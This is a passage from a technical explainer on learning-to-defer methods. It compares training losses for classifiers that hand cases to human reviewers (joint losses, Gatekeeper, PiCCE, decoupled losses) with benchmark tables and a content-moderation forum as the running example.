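On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag used a much larger model, a 28-layer network that reaches 90.47% accuracy on its own. The simulated expert was perfect on the first $k$ of the ten classes and picked a class at random for images from the others.

| Classes the expert knows | System accuracy, ρ = 0.5 | System accuracy, ρ = 1 | System accuracy, confidence baseline | Expert accuracy on deferred images, ρ = 0.5 | Expert accuracy on deferred images, ρ = 1 |
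|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.92 | 90.41 | 90.47 | 86.44 | 73.65 |
| 3 | 91.94 | 91.47 | 90.71 | 92.65 | 73.66 |
| 5 | 93.66 | 93.40 | 92.52 | 93.71 | 88.81 |
| 7 | 97.11 | 96.49 | 95.50 | 97.61 | 96.67 |
| 9 | 99.00 | 97.70 | 98.05 | 99.24 | 98.65 |

System accuracy was higher at ρ = 0.5 than at ρ = 1 for every $k$ from 1 to 9, by 0.6 points on average. Setting ρ = 0.5 gives up consistency, but the changed rule does least harm when the expert is either perfect or nearly useless, as this one is. Deferring is a good decision at any ρ when an image clearly belongs to a known class. If it clearly belongs to an unknown class, $a=0.1$, and at ρ = 0.5 the system defers only if the top label's probability is below about 0.11, which practically never happens.

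This lowered the classifier's accuracy on the images it kept. Mozannar and Sontag describe a trade-off between the two settings. With ρ below 1, the model tends to defer whenever the expert is right, while at ρ = 1 it compares the two confidences. The table also has no error bars, and a half-point difference between two training runs isn't much evidence by itself.

The advantage over the confidence baseline was largest when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the joint loss at ρ = 1 reached 70.12% accuracy with 36% coverage, while the baseline reached 62.33% with 73% coverage. The published figures imply that the expert was right on roughly 70% of the deferred images in both systems, so much of the gain came from deferring more images instead of leaving them to a weak classifier. This was sensible, and the joint system deferred less as the classifier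 improved, with coverage rising to 71% when all 50,000 training images were used. The baseline's coverage stayed between 66% and 75% throughout.

The gains on CIFAR-100 also came with more deferral. The joint loss had lower coverage than the baseline at every level of expert knowledge that Mozannar and Sontag tried.

### Real human mistakes in CIFAR10H

CIFAR10H contains about fifty crowdworker labels for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by picking one of each image's labels at random. This annotator was right 95.22% of the time and made more mistakes on some classes, such as cats, than on others.

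Only the 10,000 images had human answers, so the researchers used half for training and half for testing, across ten random splits. They first trained a model on the 5,000 training images to predict the annotator's errors. They then used it to predict errors on the 50,000 ordinary training images, and trained on both sets with the joint loss and ρ = 1. A simpler variant first trained on the ordinary images, then used the 5,000 to learn when to defer.

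| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on kept images | Expert accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss, filled-in expert errors | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.20 | 93.18 |
| Joint loss, two steps | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 | 92.77 |
| Confidence baseline | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 | 90.94 |

The joint loss raised system accuracy by 1.2 points but required far more human work. Per 10,000 images, it made 120 fewer errors than the baseline and sent 2,781 more images to the annotator, or about 23 extra human decisions for each error avoided. With a deferral cost $c$, the joint system is better only if $c$ is below about 0.043. The baseline is better for a forum that counts each review as a tenth of an error.

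On the other hand, the baseline saved human effort but was slightly less accurate than the annotator working alone. The joint system was about a percentage point more accurate than the annotator while sending only half of the images to a person, so it combined the strengths of the model and the annotator.

Lowering ρ would have been risky on this task because the annotator is right so often. At ρ = 0, the classifier would have learned labels from fewer than 5% of the images. By the rule above, ρ = 0.5 would also have favoured deferring nearly every image, since the annotator's accuracy is above 90% on every class.

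Mozannar and Sontag made a fairer comparison on chest X-rays by holding coverage equal. They trained a network for three epochs with ordinary cross-entropy and one more with the weighted loss, choosing ρ on validation data for each of five conditions. The simulated radiologist was always right on images showing a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and right 70% of the time on the rest. The researchers then set the deferral threshold to give each method the same coverage, at levels from none to full. The joint method did better than the confidence baseline over the whole range. Its best AU-ROC, the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.016 to 0.043 higher. So extra deferral doesn't explain all of the joint loss's advantage, at least on this task.

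For a forum, the most relevant test is on 24,783 tweets with simulated annotators whose accuracy depended on the dialect. Mozannar and Sontag searched for ρ on validation data but report results for ρ = 1, which were about level with the confidence baseline. The changed rule suggests why a lower ρ would have helped little. These annotators were fairly good on both dialects, so favoring deferral would mostly have moved tweets away from a classifier that was doing well on them.

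### Weighting by whether the model is right

Gatekeeper, the fine-tuning loss that Rabanser and colleagues designed for cascades of a small and a larger model, weights examples by the small *model's* correctness. Write κ for the weight on correct examples (α in their notation), $\hat y$ for the small model's current label and $p(x)$ for its output probabilities. The loss on an example is

$$\kappa\,\mathbb 1\{\hat y=y\}\,\big(-\log p_y\big)\;+\;(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb 1\{\hat y\neq y\}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\mathcal U\big),$$

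where $\mathcal U$ gives every label the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the outputs are from that and is zero when they are all equal. Fine-tuning therefore makes the model more confident where it is right and less confident where it is wrong. For language models, Rabanser and colleagues apply the loss to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer.

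The resulting confidence isn't a probability of being right. Take a two-label task and a kind of post on which the model's label is right a share $p$ of the time, with nothing in the text to show when. Setting the derivative to zero, the ideal confidence $s$ satisfies

$$s\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share of posts the model gets right | Confidence, κ = 0.1 | Confidence, κ = 0.5 | Confidence, κ = 0.9 |
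|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At κ = 0.9 the confidences are all so close to 1 that small training errors could put them in the wrong order. A low κ spreads them out. But for any κ, the ideal confidence rises with the share of correct answers, so with perfect training the ranking of cases would be the same. If the developer also reset the confidence threshold for each κ, κ would act only as a training weight and would not change which cases are deferred. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, posts that the model gets right 80% of the time would stay with it at κ = 0.5 but go to the larger model at κ = 0.1.

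### The cost to the small model's accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested Gatekeeper on four image datasets and then on language models. In the language tests, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma passed questions to the 7-billion version. The questions covered school science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They also tested Gatekeeper on models that answer questions about images or caption them.

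Their deferral score is calculated from a plot of system accuracy against the share of cases deferred. It is the improvement over deferring at random, as a fraction of the improvement from a perfect choice of cases. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the score on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. It multiplied the score by seven on an easy set of science questions and by ten on a hard set. The maximum is 1, so the untuned model must have scored no more than about 0.14 on the easy set and 0.10 on the hard one, only slightly better than random. Prompting the language model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, didn't reliably help.

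On the image datasets, the deferral score was highest at low κ, but the small model's own accuracy on all cases fell consistently as κ decreased. Deferral score and accuracy were clearly negatively correlated across settings, and the untuned model was often the most accurate. At high κ, accuracy held steady or rose slightly, but deferral improved less. The language models followed the same pattern. Rabanser and colleagues describe the small model as unlearning the harder part of the data.

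On an example that the model gets wrong, the loss only pulls the outputs towards equality. This can raise the output for the true label, but the loss doesn't favour that label over the others, so fine-tuning never directly teaches the model the right answer. If an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, training also stops using that example's true label. At low κ, the pressure towards equal probabilities on wrong answers is strong, and it will also affect similar examples that the model had right.

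A system can have a higher deferral score and still be less accurate, because the score measures each system against random and perfect deferral with its own small model. Suppose the large model is right on 90% of cases, including every case that the small one gets right, and the system defers 20% of cases. If the small model is right on 80%, random deferral gives a system accuracy of 82% and perfect deferral gives 90%. Closing half of that gap gives 86%. If fine-tuning lowers the small model's accuracy to 70%, random deferral gives 74% and perfect deferral 83.3%, so closing 80% of the gap gives only 81.5%. Something like this probably happened in the CIFAR-10 runs of Mitra and colleagues, where the lowest κ gave the best ranking and the worst cascade.

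### What carries over to human experts

Gatekeeper assumes that the large model is strictly better, so whenever it is wrong, the small model is wrong too. The ideal policy is then to defer exactly the cases the small model gets wrong. Human experts don't fit this assumption because, as Punzi and colleagues note, people and models make different kinds of errors, which is much of the reason for combining them.

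Suppose a forum's classifier is right on 88% of posts and its reviewers on 90%. If the reviewers' mistakes were all among the classifier's, no deferral policy could exceed 90%. If the mistakes were independent, at least one of the two would be right on 98.8% of posts. Much of the potential gain comes from posts that reviewers get wrong and the classifier gets right, and from posts where both are unsure but the classifier is more likely to be right, like post B. A loss that depends only on the classifier's correctness can't distinguish these posts from others.

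The same limitation makes Gatekeeper easy to use, because it needs no expert answers. A forum could fine-tune on all of its old posts, including those no current reviewer has judged, and wouldn't have to repeat the work when the team changes. ρ, by contrast, requires the reviewers' answers, or at least a model that predicts their mistakes.

A forum could use Gatekeeper to sharpen the classifier's confidence, recalibrate it, and then compare it with a separate estimate of the reviewers' accuracy. Recalibrating means checking on held-out posts how often the classifier is right at each confidence level. On posts like A, where the classifier is right 80% of the time, κ = 0.5 produces a confidence of 0.98. That is higher than the reviewers' accuracy of 95%, so without recalibration the system would let the classifier decide posts that should go to the reviewers.

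Another idea from cascades might help with the mislabelled posts that gain influence at low ρ. Rabanser and colleagues describe a training method by Wang and colleagues that leaves out tokens that both the small and the large model get wrong. Applied to reviewers, this would drop posts where the classifier and the reviewer both disagree with the recorded label, many of which are probably errors in the record. Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives these posts full weight at any ρ. But some of them will be posts that are hard for everyone, and dropping them would leave the forum with no training signal for its most difficult cases.

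## How deferral costs and extra experts weaken the classifier

A joint loss can also contain weights that, unlike ρ, the developer did not choose. They appear when a forum adds a deferral cost or more reviewers to Mozannar and Sontag's loss, in which the labels and "defer" share one softmax. The ideal decisions are still correct, but in practice the classifier is often less accurate than the same model trained without deferral. Researchers call this *underfitting*.

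### How a price becomes a weight on wrong labels

Each weight in the shared-softmax loss is a choice's saving over the most expensive one. With a deferral cost $c$ between 0 and 1, the weights are as follows:

| Choice | Cost, expert right | Weight, expert right | Cost, expert wrong | Weight, expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + c |
| Each wrong label | 1 | 0 | 1 | c |
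| Defer | c | 1 − c | 1 + c | 0 |

The problem arises in the last column, where the expert errs. Deferring then incurs a loss of $1+c$, and because the loss for a wrong label is lower by $c$, training rewards even wrong labels. With $K$ labels, the weights in that column add up to $1+Kc$. For 100 labels and $c=0.1$, the total is 11. The true label has 1.1 of this, or 10%, and the other 90% is spread over the 99 wrong labels.

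The same loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus $Kc$ times a cross-entropy that pulls the outputs towards equal probabilities for every label. Developers sometimes add a small amount of this second term, called *label smoothing*, to stop a network from becoming overconfident. Here it has ten times the weight of the ordinary loss, so these examples have a total weight of 11, compared with 1.9 for an example that the expert gets right.

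On average over similar cases, label $k$ has weight $\eta_k+c(1-q)$ and "defer" has weight $(1-c)q$, where $q$ is the expert's chance of being right. "Defer" therefore has the largest ideal output when $q-c$ is above the top label's probability, which is the correct rule. But the deferral cost $c$ shrinks the gap between the labels' ideal outputs. For example, if an image's top label has probability 0.80, its runner-up has 0.10, and the expert is right half the time, the ideal outputs for these two labels are 0.53 and 0.07 without a deferral cost. With $c=0.1$ and 100 labels, they are 0.13 and 0.02, while the other 98 labels together get 0.78.

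In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) identified this hidden smoothing as the cause of underfitting. They argue that with a gap that small and a limited training set, a network can easily rank a wrong label above the right one. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert and raised the deferral cost from 0 towards 1. The small network's accuracy fell considerably even on its own training images, which rules out overfitting, and its outputs became steadily more even. The one-vs-all loss had the same problem once they extended it to include a cost.

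The damage depends heavily on the number of labels. With the forum's two labels and $c=0.1$, the true label still has 92% of the class weight, so the forum can probably ignore the effect. If it sorted posts into 30 policy categories, the true label's share would drop to 28%.

### Taking the smoothing out

One remedy from Narasimhan and colleagues is to train with the deferral cost $c$ set to 0. The developer estimates the label probabilities and the expert's chance of being right, and subtracts $c$ from the expert's chance only when deciding whether to defer. A single training run then works for any cost.

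They recommend a hybrid loss for this, with a softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for the expert. The shared softmax gives poorly calibrated estimates of the expert's accuracy, and the one-vs-all loss may estimate label probabilities badly when there are many labels. They also show that estimation errors raise the system's error plus cost above the best achievable by at most $1+c$ times the average total error in the label probabilities, plus twice the average error in the expert's estimated accuracy. If both averages are 0.05 and $c=0.1$, the bound is 0.155. The bound is loose, but it doesn't grow with the number of labels unless the estimates get worse.

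Their other remedy trains the model with the deferral cost $c$ set to zero, then freezes the label outputs and retrains only the "defer" output. The loss pushes that output up with weight 1 when the classifier is wrong, and down with weight $c$ when the expert is right and $1+c$ when the expert is wrong. The deferral cost no longer affects the classifier, but each new cost requires another round of training.

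Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, wanted to avoid this retraining and fix the loss itself. (Their objection doesn't really apply to the first remedy, which needs no retraining when the cost changes.) They noticed that the extra weight $c(1-q)$ has a purpose only for the top label, because that is the one the system compares with "defer". Their loss therefore gives the extra weight to a single label, whichever one the classifier currently ranks highest:

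$$-\log p_y\;-\;c\,\mathbb 1\{m\neq y\}\,\log\max_{k}p_k\;-\;(1-c)\,\mathbb 1\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp .$$

If the classifier's current label is wrong, this rewards a mistake, but only with weight $c$, compared with 1 for the true label. At $c=0.1$, the true label always has at least 91% of the class weight, regardless of the number of labels. In the example above, the ideal outputs become 0.57 for the top label, 0.07 for the runner-up and 0.30 for "defer". Liu and colleagues proved that the loss is consistent for the shared softmax, the one-vs-all loss and a third design called the asymmetric softmax.

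The experiment used CIFAR-100 and a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the error rate plus the deferral costs, in percent.

| Deferral cost | Shared softmax | Shared softmax, corrected | One-vs-all | One-vs-all, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.18 | 20.56 | 24.69 | 22.86 |
| 0.2 | 25.37 | 22.37 | 31.45 | 23.60 |
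| 0.3 | 31.65 | 23.76 | 42.66 | 23.99 |
| 0.4 | 35.32 | 24.41 | 50.65 | 25.20 |

At a deferral cost of 0.4, the correction lowered the shared softmax's total by 10.9 points. Coverage rose only from 87.1% to 88.1%, so lower deferral costs account for only about 0.4 points of the reduction. Most of the rest presumably came from a better classifier, and its accuracy stayed nearly constant as the deferral cost rose.

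The gains were smaller with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which fits the formula, although CIFAR-10 is also an easier task. At a cost of 0.4 and with the usual image augmentation, the shared softmax's total fell from 19.24 to 15.20. At a cost of 0.1, the correction sometimes made little difference. With a weaker expert on CIFAR-100, for instance, it lowered the total from 22.97 to 22.82.

### Every correct expert adds a term

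Extra experts can cause underfitting even when deferral is free. In the extended shared-softmax loss, each correct expert adds a term. If $n$ experts are right on an example, the derivative with respect to the score behind output $i$ is

$$(1+n)\,p_i-\mathbb 1\{i\text{ is the true label or a correct expert}\}.$$

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* points out that an example counts seven times in training when six of eight experts get it right. An example that every expert gets wrong counts only once. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training gives the most weight to examples where the choice between classifier and expert matters least.

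A little algebra shows where the extra weight goes. Let $s$ be the sum of the outputs for the real labels, and let $\tilde p_y=p_y/s$ be the true label's share of that sum. The loss is then

$$-\log\tilde p_y\;+\;\Big[-\log s-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\log p_{\perp,j}\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classifier loss, and its weight is 1 however many experts there are. The bracket is a loss for choosing between the classifier and the experts, and its total weight is $1+n$, where $n$ is the number of experts who are right. With eight experts, it is as if the deferrer weight α₂ were anywhere from 1 to 9 times α₁.

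The two parts are linked because $s$, the labels' total, depends on the label scores. When six experts are right, the bracket is lowest at $s=1/7$. If $s$ is above that, training lowers the label scores, the highest one fastest. A classifier that is confidently right on an easy post can therefore become less confident when the reviewers are also right.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, argue that this kind of underfitting is inherent in learning with several experts. The ideal label outputs are the true probabilities divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. A single expert can at most double the divisor, but with several experts it grows with their number. On post A, where the top label has probability 0.80 and reviewers are right 95% of the time, the ideal outputs are:

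| Reviewers | Top label | Other label | Each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.103 | 0.487 |
| 8 | 0.093 | 0.023 | 0.110 |
| 32 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

The best decision is the same in every row, but the outputs that express it get closer together. This shrinking gap probably explains only part of why the classifier weakens. The top label's output stays four times the other label's in every row, whereas a deferral cost also brings their ratio closer to one. The growing weight of the bracket may matter at least as much, especially when the same layers compute the label scores and the "defer" scores.

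Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding experts on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. Each simulated expert specialised in five dog breeds. It was 88% accurate on those breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and it guessed on everything else. System error rose as experts were added, even though each new one covered different breeds and should have helped. Between 4 and 20 experts, the error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the shared softmax and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss. Coverage with the shared softmax stayed at about 89%, so its higher error didn't come from sending more photos to the experts.

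### PiCCE

If the developer knew which expert was best for each case, the loss could include only that expert's term, and the divisor would never exceed 2. Without that knowledge, the developer could use the expert with the highest "defer" output, by analogy with the 2024 correction for costs, but gradient descent would handle the resulting loss badly. An expert's term counts only if that expert is right, so when the highest output shifts from an expert who is right to one who is wrong, the term vanishes and the loss jumps.

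Liu and colleagues avoid the jump by choosing only among the experts who got the example right. They call the method PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". With a softmax, the loss is

$$-\log p_y-\log\max_{j:\,m_j=y}p_{\perp,j},$$

without the second term if every expert is wrong. When two correct experts swap places, their outputs are equal at that moment, so the loss changes smoothly in value. An example now counts at most twice, and the divisor is one plus the probability that at least one expert is right.

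The table gives system error in percent, averaged over three runs, for the smallest and largest group of experts.

| Task and loss | Experts | Usual loss, smallest group | Usual loss, largest group | PiCCE, smallest group | PiCCE, largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 4 to 20 | 18.48 | 21.13 | 18.32 | 18.11 |
| ImageNet, softmax | 4 to 20 | 42.74 | 48.00 | 42.10 | 41.32 |
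| ImageNet, one-vs-all | 4 to 20 | 45.77 | 66.56 | 42.41 | 42.25 |
| Bone images, softmax | 2 to 8 | 15.17 | 16.72 | 15.23 | 13.35 |
| Colon tissue, softmax | 2 to 8 | 1.32 | 3.35 | 1.22 | 2.04 |

The bone images, microscope pictures of collagen fibres in mice, are the most relevant to a forum. They have only three labels, and all eight experts are professional annotators. With the usual softmax loss, going from two annotators to eight made the system worse and lowered coverage from 61% to 44%. With PiCCE, the extra annotators improved the system, and coverage fell only from 69% to 61%. So having few labels doesn't protect a forum from the effect of extra reviewers, as it does from the effect of deferral costs.

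PiCCE didn't remove the problem everywhere, and its error on colon tissue still rose from 1.22% to 2.04%. Only two of the pathologists were real, and the researchers simulated the others with the same accuracy. This probably violated their consistency proof's requirement that each case have a unique best expert. The proof also requires that adding the best expert to any group of the others raises the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding anyone else would.

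### Correct experts who lose weight

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* describes a drawback of picking a single winner. A correct expert who isn't the current leader has a derivative of $2p_{\perp,j}$, which is always positive, so training lowers that expert's output. Suppose a generalist and a specialist are both right, with outputs of 0.30 and 0.20. Their derivatives are −0.40 and +0.40, so training raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's at the same rate.

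The researchers built a task to test this. Rare cases make up 15% of the data. On these, the classifier and a generalist are each right 60% of the time and a specialist 75%, so the system should send them to the specialist. Both experts are right on 55% of the rare cases, only the specialist on 20% and only the generalist on 5%. The classifier should answer all other cases. In five runs, PiCCE never sent a rare case to the specialist. Its system accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the one-vs-all loss. The usual shared-softmax loss reached only 55.4% because it deferred 87% of all cases.

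This result doesn't contradict the consistency proof. With two experts, the proof requires only that the specialist be more accurate than the generalist, which is true on the rare cases. However, the loss has two local minima. If the specialist leads, it gets credit for 75% of the rare cases and the generalist for 5%. If the generalist leads, it gets credit for 60% and the specialist for 20%. The loss is lower at the first minimum, but training doesn't move there from the second. The generalist probably leads early because it is more accurate on the other 85% of cases (45% against 15%).

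On a forum, the specialist might be the one reviewer who reads a minority dialect. If the other reviewers also usually classify posts in that dialect correctly, PiCCE may never learn to send those posts to the specialist.

### The decoupled loss

The remedy proposed in the same paper is to take the experts out of the softmax. The labels have a softmax of their own, with outputs $p_k$, and each expert has a sigmoid output $u_j$, which estimates that expert's chance of being right:

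$$-\log p_y-\alpha_2\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\mathbb 1\{m_j=y\}\log u_j+\mathbb 1\{m_j\neq y\}\log(1-u_j)\Big].$$

The loss is a weighted sum of a classifier loss, with weight α₁ = 1, and a deferrer loss, in which each expert's term has weight α₂ (λ/J in the paper's notation). The system defers to the expert with the highest $u_j$ if that value is above the highest $p_k$. With one expert, no deferral cost and α₂ = 1, the loss is identical to the hybrid loss of Narasimhan and colleagues.

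The derivatives are $p_k-\mathbb 1\{k=y\}$ for a label's score and $\alpha_2(u_j-\mathbb 1\{m_j=y\})$ for an expert's. The first contains no expert terms, so six correct reviewers have the same direct effect on the label scores as none. Every correct expert's score goes up, regardless of which score is highest. On post A the ideal outputs are 0.80 and 0.20 for the labels and 0.95 for each reviewer, whether the forum has one reviewer or 32.

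Under plain gradient descent, doubling α₂ doubles the effective learning rate for the expert outputs but doesn't change the ideal solution. If the classifier and the deferrer share no parameters, α₂ doesn't change where training converges, even for small networks and small training sets, because neither part's minimum depends on the other. In that case, α₂ affects the result only if training stops early.

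The theory gives some guidance on its size. The gap between the system's error and the lowest possible error is at most

$$\max\Big\{2\sqrt2,\;\sqrt{2/\alpha_2}\Big\}$$

times the square root of the surrogate's own gap. The factor is 2.83 for any α₂ of at least ¼ and grows below that, so the researchers suggest ¼ as a floor. The bound is too loose to settle much. A surrogate within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees only that system error is within 28 points of the best. A more useful piece of advice is to fix the weight per expert. If a developer fixes the total at 2 instead, each expert's weight falls from 0.25 with 8 experts to 0.06 with 32, and the deferrer learns about each of them more slowly.

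### When both parts share a network

Most systems compute the label scores and the expert scores from the same layers. The derivatives stay separate at the scores, but the shared layers receive their sum, so α₂ affects which features the network learns. When capacity or data are limited, this also affects the classifier's accuracy. An appendix to the paper describes changing α₂ as shifting emphasis between the two tasks and concludes that no single value is best in theory. It suggests a larger weight when the classifier is already strong and choosing the right expert is the hard part, and a more moderate one when the labels are hard to fit or the expert answers are noisy.

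The number of experts also affects the classifier. At α₂ = ½, the expert terms' gradients on the shared layers can have a combined weight of up to 4 with 8 experts and up to 16 with 32. If the experts make the same mistakes, these gradients add up instead of cancelling. Fixing the weight per expert, as advised, therefore maintains the deferrer's learning speed but may leave the classifier with too little influence on the shared layers.

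The CIFAR-10 experiment in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* used a shared network, with α₂ = ½ chosen on validation data. The best simulated expert was right on 70% of images, and each additional expert's accuracy was one percentage point lower than the last. Whenever a weaker expert was right, all the stronger ones were too, so the additional experts were redundant and could not help the system. The results are averages over four runs, and classifier accuracy is measured on all images.

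| Loss | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 16 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier accuracy, 32 experts | Coverage, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.957 |
| Classifier alone | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| One-vs-all | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.844 | 0.798 |
| PiCCE | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.880 | 0.636 |
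| Asymmetric softmax | 0.860 | 0.827 | 0.783 | 0.680 | 0.484 |
| Shared softmax | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.712 | 0.872 | 0.305 |

Only the decoupled loss beat a classifier with no experts. The asymmetric softmax weakened its classifier the most. It estimates each expert's accuracy with a sigmoid, as the decoupled loss does, but that sigmoid also uses the label scores, so errors in estimating the experts' accuracy also affect the label predictions. Extra experts can harm deferral as well as the classifier. With 32 experts, the shared softmax's classifier was still right on 87% of images, but the system sent 70% of the images to experts who were right at most 70% of the time.

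As Liu and colleagues would predict, PiCCE's accuracy didn't fall as experts were added, but the method deferred far too often at every group size. The two papers don't conflict, because the PiCCE experiments compared the method with the losses it was meant to fix, not with a plain classifier.

However, this was an easy test for the shared layers. Which experts were right on each image was random and didn't depend on what the image showed, so the deferrer had to learn only one constant per expert. It would need more from the shared features if the experts' accuracy depended on the content.

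The researchers also used CIFAR10H, the crowdworker labels for CIFAR-10, with a frozen network and up to 20 annotators. With 20 annotators, system accuracy was 96.1% for the decoupled loss, 95.3% for PiCCE and 95.1% for the shared softmax. Workload differed much more, with the decoupled system sending 470 of every 1,000 images to people, PiCCE 601 and the shared softmax 817. Some annotators had labelled as few as 200 of the 10,000 images, and the researchers filled in the missing answers from class-level statistics, so this is only partly a test with real people.

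On a third task, predicting forest types from map data with five trained models as experts, the decoupled system reached 93.4% accuracy, against 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the system's own classifier was right on 94.1% of all cases, so the system would have done better by never deferring. This classifier's gain over the one trained alone must have come from the shared layers or the choice of when to stop training, because the label loss is the same in both.

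### What a decoupled classifier can't do

The link between experts and labels that causes underfitting also lets a classifier adapt to its experts. With separate networks, the decoupled loss trains the same classifier as staged training, whatever the value of α₂. The forum's swear-word classifier would again label every post acceptable, and system accuracy would stay at 88% instead of reaching 100%. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in methods that simply compare the classifier's confidence with the expert's.

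The 2026 benchmarks provide little evidence about this effect. The redundant CIFAR-10 experts were equally good on every kind of image, so their skills gave the classifier no basis for specialising, and on CIFAR10H the network was frozen. None of the tests paired a weak classifier with a half-perfect expert, the setting in which joint training had clearly beaten staged training.

A forum with a small classifier could put an expert-correct weight ρ below 1 on the label term of the decoupled loss. This would help the classifier specialise and leave the estimates of the reviewers' accuracy unchanged. If the reviewers' accuracy doesn't depend on the true label, the ideal label probabilities also stay the same, so a low ρ wouldn't favour deferral as it does in the shared softmax. The forum would still have to check separately how often the classifier is right in each section, because the swear-word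 classifier can't tell a general post from a gaming post. Its own confidence would be too low on the posts it handles well and too high on the ones it gets wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

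## Setting how many cases go to people

A forum whose reviewers can read 200 posts a day needs a way to set the human share. The loss weights α₁ and α₂ are a poor tool for this because raising α₂ can lower the human share, raise it or leave it unchanged. It lowered the share in the swear-word example, but early in training it can move decisions towards people. With the decoupled loss and separate networks, it makes no difference once training has converged.

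A developer can also directly control the share of cases that go to people by penalizing each deferral, capping that share, or setting a threshold on the deferral score after training.

### Costs and limits in one example

Suppose that a forum gets three equally common kinds of post. Its reviewers are right 90% of the time on each, but the classifier's accuracy varies:

| Kind of post | Classifier accuracy | Reviewer accuracy | Gain from deferring |
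|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With a deferral cost $c$, the best rule defers a post when the gain is at least $c$.

| Control | Posts that go to reviewers | Human share | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | Medium and hard | 67% | 91.7% |
| c = 0.15 | Hard | 33% | 88.3% |
| c = 0.35 | None | 0% | 78.3% |
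| Limit of one half | Hard, and half of medium | 50% | 90.0% |

No cost on its own produces a human share of one half. A cost from 0 up to 0.10 gives two thirds, a cost between 0.10 and 0.30 gives one third, and a cost above 0.30 gives zero. At exactly 0.10, keeping a medium post is as good as deferring it, so any share from one third to two thirds is equally good. Setting a limit of one half on the human share resolves this by sending reviewers all of the hard posts and a random half of the medium ones.

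A plot of system accuracy against the human share rises steeply over the first third, when reviewers take the hard posts, then more gently over the medium posts, and falls slightly over the easy ones. The slopes of the three straight segments are the gains in the first table (0.30, 0.10 and −0.05). Setting a cost of $c$ puts the system at the point where the slope drops below $c$, which is always a corner of the curve, while a limit can put it at any point.

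Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that costs and limits nevertheless lead to the same kind of rule. They studied the reject option, where only the classifier's own error matters, and compared three goals: minimising error plus a rejection cost, minimising error on the kept cases at a required coverage, and maximising coverage while keeping that error below a target. In all three, the best rule keeps every case on the safe side of a threshold and keeps cases exactly on the threshold with some probability. For a required coverage, this probability is the coverage still missing after the safe cases are kept, divided by the share of cases on the threshold. In the example it is (½ − ⅓)/⅓, or one half. A target of 10% error on kept posts happens to give the same rule, because the easy posts and half of the medium ones have an average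 error of exactly 10%.

The random choice is necessary only when many cases have the same score. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) likewise finds that a limit on abstentions requires randomisation for arbitrary data. A neural network gives most posts slightly different scores, so some cost will usually come close to any share the forum wants. Finding that cost is harder. If thousands of posts have gains between 0.09 and 0.11, moving the cost across that range switches all of them between the model and people.

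### Costs applied during training

This sensitivity gets worse when the cost is part of the training loss. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that small changes to the setting that trades accuracy against human effort often make coverage collapse to 0% or 100%. The worked example suggests one reason. If reviewers beat the classifier by about the same margin on every post, the whole queue moves from reviewers to the classifier when the cost rises above that margin. Joint training could amplify this jump, since a classifier that keeps fewer posts may also get less training.

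Keswani and colleagues include such a setting, λ, in their weighted sum. They add a penalty of λ times the reviewers' total voting weight, with each reviewer's cost set to 1. This adds λ to the derivative with respect to each reviewer's voting weight. On the offensive post from the earlier calculation, the derivative for the reviewer who correctly voted 1 was −0.78, and λ = 0.05 changes it only to −0.73. For a reviewer who votes 0, the derivative was zero, so the penalty raises it to 0.05 and the voting weight falls.

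Keswani and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 0.1 with 20 simulated reviewers, and about 0.05 worked best for most versions of their method. They explain that the system relies too little on the classifier when λ is smaller. At larger values, accuracy varied more between runs or came closer to the accuracy of the classifier alone.

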